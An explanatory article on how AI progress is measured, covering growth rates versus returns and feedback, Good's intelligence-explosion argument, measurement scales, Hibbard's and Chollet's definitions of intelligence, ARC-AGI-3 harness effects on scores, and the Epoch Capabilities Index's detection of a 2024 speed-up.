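# Measuring intelligence and AI progress by growth rates, returns and composite indices

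## Levels, rates, returns and feedback: what a progress measure can measure

Measuring progress in artificial intelligence (AI) means putting numbers on what AI systems can do and how quickly that changes. Engineers can state a chip's speed in operations per second, but no natural unit covers a system that both writes software and proves theorems, so researchers use substitutes. The most common is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks on which they count a system's successes. Other researchers track how a quantity grows over the years, such as a company's revenue or the length of the tasks its systems can finish, or they estimate how much progress an extra researcher or an extra dollar produces.

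In public discussion, people often substitute one of these measures for another. Someone who says that AI is advancing exponentially may mean that today's systems are very capable, that they are improving fast, that research spending is yielding good returns, or that AI is speeding up its own development. Any one of these claims can be true while the rest are false.

### Four quantities

Capability, or the level, is what a system can do at a given time. The growth rate is the proportional change in a quantity per unit of time. Returns are the extra output from a given addition of effort, computing power or money. Feedback strength is how much further improvement one improvement causes when researchers use it in the next round, and it matters only where AI systems take part in AI research.

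Suppose system P scores 100 points on a test and system Q scores 10. A year later, P scores 110 and Q scores 15. P is ahead both times and gained more points, ten against five. But Q has the higher growth rate, 50% against P's 10%. A low starting score makes a high growth rate easy to reach but hard to sustain. If Q keeps gaining five points a year, its growth rate falls to 33% in the second year and 25% in the third.

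Many writers convert a growth rate into a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double at that rate. For a yearly growth rate g, written as a fraction, the doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln(1 + g). The doubling time is about 7.3 years for P and about 1.7 years for Q. If both systems kept growing at these rates, Q would overtake P between six and seven years after the second test, but two test results are no basis for expecting that. Doubling times are common in discussions of AI largely because of the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

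Growth rates also don't show how much input the growth required. Suppose P's developer used 10% more computing power ("compute") over the year, Q's developer used three times as much, and nothing else changed. Economists would compare the two by elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input, with the others held fixed. For large changes, they usually divide the logarithm of the output ratio by the logarithm of the input ratio. P's elasticity is 1, since 10% more compute went with 10% more points. Q's is ln 1.5 / ln 3, or about 0.37. Q therefore has the higher growth rate but much lower returns to compute, and it would stop improving if its developer stopped adding compute.

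The growth rate and the elasticity don't determine how strong the feedback is. Suppose P's developer uses the improved P for research. If the ten-point gain causes five more points in the next round, those five cause two and a half, and so on, the feedback strength is 0.5 and the gains approach a total of 20 points. At a strength of 1, every round adds another ten points. At 1.2, the gains are 10, 12, 14.4 and so on, and if the rounds take equal time, progress speeds up without added staff or compute, which is called self-sustaining acceleration. A developer who bought more compute every year could produce the same curve, so the curve alone is weak evidence of feedback.

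### Good's intelligence explosion

The interest in feedback goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He added that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, dates Good's first description of the idea to 1959, a few years before it was named.

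The argument mixes all four quantities. The definition concerns a level, and the word "explosion" concerns a rate. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good had said that by "explosive" he meant far faster than had ever occurred before in any science. He also made claims about returns. The physicist B. V. Bowden had remarked on television that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since the usual method of making human brains was easier. Good granted that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build it could get ultraintelligence for double the cost. The 1962 essay placed the steep increase in cost earlier. Going from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard to one with that of a baby would cost many times as much, and going on from there to the baby Newton only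 a small percentage more.

Good offered no measurements for any of this, not even for the feedback on which his conclusion rests. Even if a machine can design a better machine, the next improvement may be larger or smaller than the last, and it may come quickly or slowly. Good considered that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but judged this unlikely. His guess at the date, 1978, was wrong. He left open how strongly progress in AI feeds back into the making of AI, a question that later researchers could at least try to answer with data. This feedback is now usually called recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems, though authors differ on how strong the contribution must be.

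One common way to write the question down comes from the economics of growth, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, takes it as a starting point:

dA/dt = k · A^r

Here A is some measure of capability, dA/dt is the amount by which it rises per unit of time, and k is a constant. The exponent r is an elasticity, the percentage by which the yearly gain rises when capability rises by 1%. If r is 0, capability rises by the same amount every year, so the curve is a straight line. If r is between 0 and 1, the yearly gains get bigger but the growth rate falls. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant, which is what "exponential" means. If r is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising, and mathematically A reaches infinity at a finite date. Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally; *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats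 it as a sign that the equation must stop fitting reality before then.

The value of r in the equation depends on how someone chose to assign a number to A, so estimating r would not be enough on its own to answer Good's question.

### What kind of number a score is

The standard vocabulary for this problem comes from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured, without reaching agreement. In response, Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, proposed sorting scales into four types by how one can change their numbers and still use them for the same purpose. The numbers on a nominal scale are only labels, like those on football shirts, so one can swap them freely. The other three types matter for AI.

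An ordinal scale records only order. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where a higher number means a harder mineral but the gap between 3 and 4 need not equal the gap between 7 and 8. Any transformation that keeps the order preserves all the information in the scale. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, one unit means the same amount of difference everywhere. The zero is a convention, so one can multiply all the values by a constant and add another, as in converting to Fahrenheit, but 20 degrees is not "twice as hot" as 10. A ratio scale, such as length or weight, also has a true zero, so "twice as much" has a meaning. One can only multiply its values by a constant, as in converting inches to feet.

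Percentage growth is meaningful only on a ratio scale. If the test's zero were a convention, its designers could add 100 points to every score in the example above. P would then go from 200 to 210 and Q from 110 to 115. The gains would still be ten and five points, but P's growth rate would be 5% and Q's about 4.5%, reversing their ranking by growth without any change in either system.

Acceleration, in the plain sense that this year's gain is larger than last year's, needs at least an interval scale. Take a system that scores 10, 20 and 30 in three successive years. The gains are equal and progress looks steady. Square the scores and they become 100, 400 and 900, with gains of 300 and then 500, so progress is speeding up. Take square roots instead and the gains are about 1.3 and then 1.0, so it is slowing down. If the scale is only ordinal, all three versions carry the same information,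 and whether progress sped up has no answer. On an interval scale squaring is not allowed. The permitted changes multiply both gains by the same constant, and the comparison between them survives. (To claim that the *percentage* growth rate is rising, one needs a true zero as well.)

Counts of correct answers on a benchmark are ratio-scale numbers, so a model with 60 right answers has 50% more than a model with 40. It is not necessarily 50% better at mathematics, because the questions may get harder unevenly and nobody has shown that equal steps in score match equal steps in skill. Psychologists faced the same difficulty in testing people. Stevens described intelligence tests as ordinal scales meant to approximate interval scales. A later version of his table of measurement scales, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists raw scores under "ordinal" and standard scores, the kind used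 for IQ, under "interval" with a question mark.

Statisticians have never fully accepted Stevens's scheme. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object to using it to guide the design of statistical software, and say that those who do so have ignored both the classical criticisms and decades of work in data analysis. Stevens himself conceded that averaging ordinal scores, though strictly improper, is often fruitful, and he saw no good in outlawing it. Someone who wants to know which of two models does better on average can therefore average the scores without much harm. Stevens's concession helps less with acceleration, because the three versions of the same scores give three different answers whether or not one accepts the typology.

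### Chess ratings: one record, three curves

Chess shows how much can turn on the choice of scale even where the data are excellent. The Elo system, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised, rates players from their results against one another. Its formula ties the gap between two ratings to the odds that the stronger player wins: each tenfold rise in the odds adds 400 points. Suppose a chess program starts level with some fixed opponent and gains 400 points every five years. Leaving draws aside, its record looks like this:

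| Years elapsed | Elo lead over the opponent | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 10 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 15 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The three columns describe the same games, but progress is linear in Elo points and exponential in odds, which double about every year and a half. The share of games won has nearly stopped rising. It grew by 41 percentage points in the first five years and by less than one in the last five.

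Papers have contrasted chess, where computers supposedly improve only linearly, with fields where progress is exponential. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that chess progress is linear when measured in Elo, and could equally be described as exponential improvement in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The exponent r also depends on the scale. If A grows exponentially, r is 1. If the same progress is measured by the logarithm of A, which is essentially how odds are converted to Elo points, r is 0.

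Elo ratings and the odds of winning are both legitimate scales. Elo is an interval scale with an arbitrary zero, on which a 100-point gain multiplies the odds by the same factor at any level of play, as long as the model behind the ratings holds. The odds themselves form a ratio scale. Both measure the chance of winning, which for a competitive game is close to what people mean by ability, although few would call a program a thousand times better at chess because its odds are a thousand times better. In programming or research, where the goal is seldom to beat an opponent, such scales match ability less closely, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* leaves open whether there is a fact about which scale is natural. The claim that chess programs are accelerating is therefore incomplete without a unit.

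### Combining many tests

Chess is a single activity. To rate AI systems in general, researchers have to combine results from many separate tests into one number, called a composite index. The simplest kind is an average. For example, if model M scores 80 in mathematics and 40 in coding, and model N scores 50 and 65, then M leads 60 to 57.5 with equal weights. If coding counts double, N leads 60 to about 53. An average also assumes that intervals are equal across tests, so that a point in mathematics is worth as much as a point in coding.

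The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, replaces the plain average with a statistical model that places AI models and benchmarks on one scale. Methods like this can account for tests of unequal difficulty, but the people who assemble the index still choose which abilities to test, and so what counts as "general" capability.

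## Two definitions of intelligence as a rate: Hibbard and Chollet

Some researchers start from a definition of intelligence and derive a test from it, instead of picking tests and combining the scores. Two of these definitions contain a rate. In 2011 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, proposed grading an agent by how fast certain mathematical functions grow. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed grading a system by how much new skill it gains from a given amount of experience. Neither rate measures how fast AI improves from year to year.

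### Hibbard's prediction game

In *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*, Hibbard proposes an alternative to a measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Their measure adds up the rewards an agent collects in every environment a computer program could generate, with more weight on environments that have shorter programs. Hibbard objects that harder environments usually need longer programs, so they count for less, and all the environments beyond some level of complexity together count for less than a single simple one. He also objects that the measure counts rewards from the first step, whereas people get time to learn before anyone judges them.

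His alternative is a game between two programs, an evader and a predictor, with the agent under test playing the predictor. In each round, both output a 0 or a 1, and each can use the other's moves from all earlier rounds. The predictor wins if the digits match; otherwise the evader wins. The predictor "learns to predict" an evader if, after some round, it never guesses wrong again.

Take four very simple evaders. One always plays 0, one always plays 1, one copies the predictor's previous digit, and one flips it. Hibbard describes a predictor that keeps a list of candidate evaders, guesses whatever the first remaining candidate would play, and strikes off every candidate that the real move contradicts. Against the flipping evader, with 0 standing in for the missing digit before round 1, the game goes like this:

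| Round | Predictor's guess | Evader's digit | Candidates struck off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | "always 0" and "copy" |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | "always 1" |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | none; only "flip" remains |

From round 4 on, the predictor is always right.

A cleverer evader could simulate the predictor and play the opposite of its guess, but that takes computing time. A predictor with enough time can work through all the programs its opponent might be running. Hibbard proved in earlier work that for any computable, increasing time limit, there is a predictor that learns to predict every evader that runs within the limit, and an evader that escapes every predictor that runs within it. So no agent beats every opponent, and Hibbard grades an agent by the time limit of the opponents it can beat.

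For this he needs the limits in order. He starts from a list g₁, g₂, g₃ and so on of the primitive recursive functions, which are the functions that a program can compute with ordinary arithmetic and loops whose number of repetitions it works out before the loop starts. The m-th time limit, for round n, is the largest value that any of the first m functions has reached so far:

f_m(n) = max { g_i(j) : i ≤ m, j ≤ n }

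Let E_m be the set of evaders that, from some round on, take fewer than f_m(n) steps to produce their n-th digit. The agent's intelligence is the greatest m for which it learns to predict every evader in E_m, or 0 if it fails at m = 1. An agent whose own computing time stays within a primitive recursive limit has a finite score, but the scale has no maximum, because for any score there is an agent that reaches it.

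Hibbard suggests putting slow-growing functions first, for example the constants 1 to 100 and then n, 2n, 3n and so on up to 100n. Suppose agent A learns to predict every evader that stays below 50n steps in round n, but loses to one that stays below 51n, so it scores 150. Agent B has its limit at 60n and scores 160. Agent C scores 100 because it can handle only evaders that take fewer than 100 steps however long the game lasts. Such evaders cannot read the whole record of a long game. Going from 100 to 101 on this scale means handling evaders whose computing time grows without limit, while going from 150 to 151 raises the limit by only 2%. The scale is ordinal in Stevens's terms, so it would be a mistake to say that B is 7% more intelligent than A.

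"Growth" in this measure means the growth of a mathematical function that gives the evaders' time limit in each round. The agent is a fixed program that does not improve over the years, so if it scores 150 today, it will always score 150.

### The arbitrary part of Hibbard's measure

Alexander and Hibbard (2021), in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, argue that the 2011 proposal combined two ideas. The first is to measure a predictor by how fast the runtimes of the competitors it defeats grow. The second is to measure that growth by position on a list, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

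The example shows that the scores depend on the arbitrary order of the list. If n² is moved up to second place, right after the constant 1, agents A, B and C all fail at the second step and tie with a score of 1, even though their play hasn't changed. They fail because n² eventually exceeds 50n, 60n and any other multiple of n.

Alexander and Hibbard survey other ways of comparing growth and derive an intelligence measure from each. Two of them use notation that is standard in computer science. Big-O notation states that one function grows no faster than another, up to a constant factor, and Big-Theta notation states that the two grow equally fast, up to a constant factor. This sorting puts A and B in the same class, because 50n and 60n differ only by a constant factor, and leaves C in a lower one. The ten-point gap between A and B is lost, and each agent gets a class instead of a number,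 so we can no longer measure how many points separate two agents. I find it hard to see what would make any one of these methods the correct one, so the choice has to depend on what the user wants to distinguish.

Nobody can measure such a score in a real contest, since "never wrong again" covers infinitely many rounds. Hibbard also offered a version for machines with finitely many internal states, which he considered more realistic because the universe holds only a finite amount of information. This version limits the evader's number of states instead of its computing time, but learning to predict an evader still means never being wrong again after some round. The four evaders above are the only ones with a single state. The predictor in the table learns to predict all of them within three rounds but fails against a two-state evader that alternates between 0 and 1, so Hibbard would give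 it the pair (1, 3). The first number is the level of opponent, and the second is the time the predictor needs, where less is better.

Speed of learning thus enters Hibbard's measure only as a refinement, and the resources an agent uses to win do not enter at all. Hibbard found Ben Goertzel's proposal to adjust for computing resources interesting, but he saw a use for a measure of whether an agent succeeds, regardless of the resources it uses. Chollet's definition makes the use of resources central.

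### Chollet's skill per unit of experience

Chollet separates skill from intelligence. Skill is how well a system performs a particular task, and a developer can raise it by supplying enough training data or by writing enough knowledge of the task into the program. A program can play superb chess and be unable to learn anything else. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, and it depends on three other quantities. Priors are the information about a task that the system has before it starts. Experience is the information it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the final test departs from the training situations, so that a solution that fits only those situations falls short.

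Chollet measures these with algorithmic information theory, where the information in an object is the length of the shortest program that generates it. Leaving out an average over possible courses of training, the formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ value of the task × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience) ]

Suppose two systems learn the same game to the same standard. Both start with 20 units of prior information, but the first needs 80 units of experience and the second only 20. The denominators, which add prior information and experience, are 100 and 40, so the second system is 2.5 times as intelligent on this task. If a programmer writes hints into a third system, so that it starts with 90 units of prior information and needs only 10 of experience, its denominator is also 100. It scores the same as the first system, even though it needed the least experience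 of the three.

Chollet's definition measures returns, with new skill as the output and information as the input. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's "optimization power divided by resources" has the same form. People disagree about what belongs in the denominator. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) restates the definition as the speed of skill acquisition divided by experience, knowledge and structural priors, which adds time to the measure. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker asks what kind of efficiency Chollet means. The other doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. The second speaker's view seems right to me. The choice of denominator matters in practice because a system can learn from few examples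 and still use a lot of computing power.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores efficiency

Chollet published a set of grid puzzles with his definition, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, maintains its successors. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third version, which consists of small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The designers relied on what they call core knowledge, such as objects, basic geometry and simple physics, and left out words and cultural symbols, so that people and machines would start with similar priors. They also made the private games different from the public ones, which raises the generalisation difficulty. They measure experience in actions, meaning moves that affect the game, so thinking between moves does not count.

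Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. (The statement that humans solve 100% of the games means this, and not that every tester solved every game.) For each level the designers took the action count of a good but not exceptional player, such as the third best of five who completed it. The agent's score on the level is

(human actions / agent's actions)²

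with a cap slightly above 100%. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human keeps 25% of the credit, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, and one that needs ten times as many keeps 1%. Later levels weigh more. In a game of five levels the weights are 1 to 5, out of a total of 15.

This scoring can place a less capable agent above a more capable one. Suppose one agent matches the human on the first three of five levels and then gets stuck. It scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. Another finishes all five levels but uses twice as many actions as the human on each, and scores 25%. Without the squaring, the second agent would score 50% and rank higher. The foundation squares the ratio because it thinks a linear score would be too generous to inefficient play. That preference is reasonable, but the squaring determines which of these two agents ranks higher.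 It also gives people low scores. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

A larger gap from Chollet's definition is that the score ignores everything an agent learned before the test. A developer could generate millions of similar games and train a model on them. The model would then need few actions in the real games, and its score would rise as though it had learned efficiently. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something like this happened, by accident or design, with the two earlier versions. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' numbering of colours in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned it. Keeping the games private prevents models from memorising the answers but not from training on similar games. The score therefore equals Chollet's quantity only for players with equal preparation, which outsiders can't check for a commercial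 model.

### One model, two scores

When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, according to The Decoder. On 24 July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2% for an Anthropic model. On 3 September, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, both on the semi-private games it uses to test commercial models.

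The figures come from different harnesses. A harness is the software between a model and a test that shows the model what happens in the game, carries out its moves and determines what it can still see of earlier rounds. The foundation at first wanted as little harness as possible, and it had evidence to support this preference. Researchers at Duke University had built a harness around three public games. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it, but on another game it scored 0% either way. The harness contained its designers' ideas about how to play, which in Chollet's terms are priors supplied by people.

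OpenAI objected instead to what the official harness discarded. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh each turn from a record of moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and, rather than dropping old moves, used compaction, in which the system summarises a long history and continues from the summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but the mechanism it describes is plausible and its products already use these settings.

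Chollet largely accepted the point. In remarks that The Decoder reported, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings that are open to all users of a developer's interface. He conceded "a potential parity issue" when developers use different settings, and thought it acceptable if everyone reports settings and costs. The foundation then tested Astra both ways. Its Standard harness is the same for every developer and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for several levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts (costs to the nearest thousand dollars):

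| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

The amount of reasoning matters a great deal with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. The effect with the Standard harness is irregular, since no reasoning did better than a little. Memory probably explains the difference between the harnesses, because an agent that loses part of what it has found out must find it out again or play without it, and either way it gains less skill from the same experience. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it also used 49% fewer tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) with the Provider Adapter.

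### Which score belongs to the model?

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* supports its title by pointing out that Astra with no reasoning in one harness beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the other by 34 points. But a harness of this kind holds no knowledge of the games, and it helped a weaker model much less. GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same two features, scored only 38.3% on the easier public games. Most of the gap between that score and 99.9% must come from Astra itself.

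A language model cannot play a game without a harness, so every score describes a model together with some arrangement for its memory. I think it is therefore a mistake to look for the score of the model alone. The foundation uses the two harnesses to answer separate questions. The Standard harness shows how models compare under identical conditions. The foundation believes that a future artificial general intelligence should succeed under those conditions, and defines such a system as one able to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The second score is more informative for someone who wants to know what Astra can do at work, and the human testers did keep their memories between moves.

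Measuring progress requires keeping the harness the same. On the Standard harness, the score rose eightfold, from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra. Many reports instead compare 7.8% with 99.9%, a nearly thirteenfold increase that comes partly from the change of harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made this comparison.

Even with a fixed harness, the efficiency comparison depends on whether it is made per action or per dollar. In the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize says it had expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines even after machines could finish the games. People were still far more efficient per dollar. The 99.9% run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games in the semi-private set, while the foundation paid its testers roughly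 $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Chollet's definition favours the comparison by actions because it counts information and leaves out cost.

The foundation does not claim that Astra is an AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. With the Provider Adapter at 99.9%, this set of games can no longer show whether a later model is better.

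## The Epoch Capabilities Index: many benchmarks in one number

ARC-AGI-3 had been out for less than six months when an AI system got a nearly perfect score on it. Most benchmarks become too easy in this way. Today's models all score close to 100% on the tests that could distinguish between models three years ago, and those older models score close to zero on tests that are hard enough for today's. A single test therefore rarely covers enough years to show whether progress is speeding up. The ECI combines about 40 tests of different difficulty into one scale that covers a wider range of ability. By this measure, the best models have improved almost twice as fast since the spring of 2024 as they did before. Critics question whether this change comes from the models or from the tests.

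### From scores to capability

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index. They assume that a single number C expresses how capable a model is. Each benchmark gets two numbers, a difficulty D and a slope α, which expresses how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model's expected score on a benchmark is then

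score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Its graph is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, so the formula never predicts less than 0% or more than 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Around that point, the score rises almost in a straight line with capability. Far above or below it, the score barely moves, because the test is too easy or too hard for the model.

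Running the formula backwards turns a score into a distance from the benchmark's difficulty:

C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

If two models score 88% and 27% on a benchmark with α = 1, the first is about 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and the second about 1 unit below it, so the models are 3 units apart. If α were 3, the same scores would put them only 1 unit apart, because a small difference in capability produces a large difference in score when α is high. Elo ratings use the same arithmetic, with an opponent's rating in place of the benchmark's difficulty.

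Suppose an old model, L, took only test X and scored 50%, and a new model, N, took only the harder test Y and scored 73%. A third model, M, took both tests and scored 88% on X and 27% on Y. If both slopes are 1, M is 2 units above L and N is 2 units above M, so N is 4 units above L. Y is also 3 units harder than X, and N would score about 98% on X.

The real calculation has many such bridging models, and nobody knows the difficulties or slopes in advance. A program estimates C, D and α for all models and benchmarks at once, looking for the values that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the actual ones. It slightly penalizes large values so that a model or benchmark with few scores does not get an extreme estimate.

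The scores don't determine where the scale starts or how long a unit is. Adding 5 to every C and D leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On their scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65. Epoch AI computes the public index from 41 benchmarks and rescales it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. One of the old units therefore equals about 24 points.

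The zero point is set by convention on both the original and public scales, so the ECI is at best an interval scale, and percentage differences between scores are meaningless. For example, GPT-5's score is 66% higher than GPT-4's on the original scale but 19% higher on the public one.

### What the first fit found

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark combinations. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. These figures are for scores used in the fit, which are easier to match than new ones. The models' estimated capabilities also rose in step with the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which were not used in the fit.

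Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, in which models work out where a picture was taken. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Greg Burnham's analysis, which Ho and colleagues cite, found that two numbers explain most of the variation between models. The first corresponds roughly to general capability. He named the second "Claudiness", meaning strength in coding combined with weakness in vision and mathematics. A single number therefore works fairly well for comparing language models, but it doesn't show what each developer has concentrated on.

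The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 came out possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though many people had found the earlier step more impressive. Ho and colleagues offered two explanations for the mismatch. The early models had few benchmark scores, and people may not have noticed the total gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 because so many models had appeared in between.

They then tried to separate better methods from bigger budgets, using the equation

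C = k · ln F + b

F is the amount of computation used to train the model. k measures how much capability increases for a given proportional increase in compute, and b measures the quality of the training methods. Models in one family share the same methods, so differences in capability within a family give an estimate of k. Three families of Meta's LLaMA models had enough data, and their average k was 0.168. At that value, ten times the compute raises capability by about 0.39 units, or 9 points on the public index.

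Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 units a year. Dividing this by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives roughly 6, so each year developers needed about one sixth as much training compute as the year before to reach the same capability. Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of this compute requirement, therefore grew about sixfold a year. The frontier as a whole rose by 0.55 units a year, so on these central estimates, better methods account for slightly more than half of the improvement and additional compute for the rest.

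The sixfold figure is weak evidence, because k comes from twelve models in three families, all made by one company. Two of the families give improvements of four and five times a year, and the third gives twenty. Ho and colleagues found no explanation for the outlier and put the full range at 1 to 50. They also assumed that k is the same for small and large models, but lacked the data to test this. These uncertainties also affect estimates of feedback in AI research that are calibrated with the ECI.

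### How soon would an acceleration show?

If AI systems began to speed up AI research, the index should climb faster. Ho and colleagues tested how quickly anyone would notice. They simulated scores in which capability suddenly starts rising two, four or eight times as fast, while new benchmarks keep getting harder at a steady pace. They fitted the index to these scores, fitted a line with one bend to the frontier, and compared the line's slope before and after the bend.

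With realistic noise in the scores, the method detected a doubling of speed within two to three months if all models sped up. Noise affected detection time more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising the noise from half to four times the realistic level made detection take about four times as long.

In artificial data without any acceleration, the method also raised false alarms 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If one period in ten contained a real doubling and the method caught every one, a hundred periods would produce 10 correct alarms and about 34 false ones, so fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be right. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method as a prompt for further investigation.

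### The break of April 2024

The method placed a bend in the real data at April 2024, with the frontier rising by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. This speed-up of 1.95 times is just below the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues had chosen. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gives the rates on the public scale as about 8 points a year before the bend and 15 after it. It extends the data back to December 2021 but describes the values from before 2023 as highly uncertain. The earlier slope and the size of the speed-up depend partly on those values.

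Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that the break roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with greater use of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts. More recently, Epoch AI has drawn separate lines for models with and without reasoning. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

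| Release | Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | fixed |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 | fixed |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

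Epoch AI describes the rise since September 2024 as linear, so progress on this index sped up once and did not keep accelerating over the period in the table.

The bend comes five months before the first reasoning models, which counts against the idea that they caused it. The method may explain the early date, since a line that bends without a gap has to start climbing before a sudden jump in order to meet it. But Epoch AI's figures also show that models without reasoning were improving faster. Their best score rose by only 1.4 points in the thirteen months from GPT-4 to the GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024, and then by 10 points in the eleven months to GPT-4.5. The scores' uncertainty intervals extend several points on either side, so the slow start could be partly chance. If the speedup is real, something besides reasoning changed in 2024, possibly the training or the tests.

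### Does the curve create the intervals?

In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that AI capability has no good y-axis, meaning no interval scale. He compares the ECI to IQ. Test designers convert people's ranks into IQ points by assuming that intelligence follows a bell curve, so the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only under that assumption. The spacing of ECI scores similarly depends on assuming a logistic curve.

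On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that improves from 27% to 50%, then to 88%, then to 98% gains 1, 2 and 1.9 units of capability under the logistic curve, so the last step is nearly as big as the one before it. If capability rose in a straight line with the score, the gains would be in the proportion 23 to 38 to 10, and the last step would be only about a quarter as big as the one before it.

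The data barely help in choosing between these curves. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and as *General capability* points out, it fitted about as well as the logistic curve, with an R² of 0.868 compared with 0.864 for the logistic. There was more evidence in chess, where the keepers of the ratings replaced one curve with another because weaker players won more often than the old curve predicted. For AI benchmarks, the corresponding evidence comes from scores near 0% and 100%, which are very noisy.

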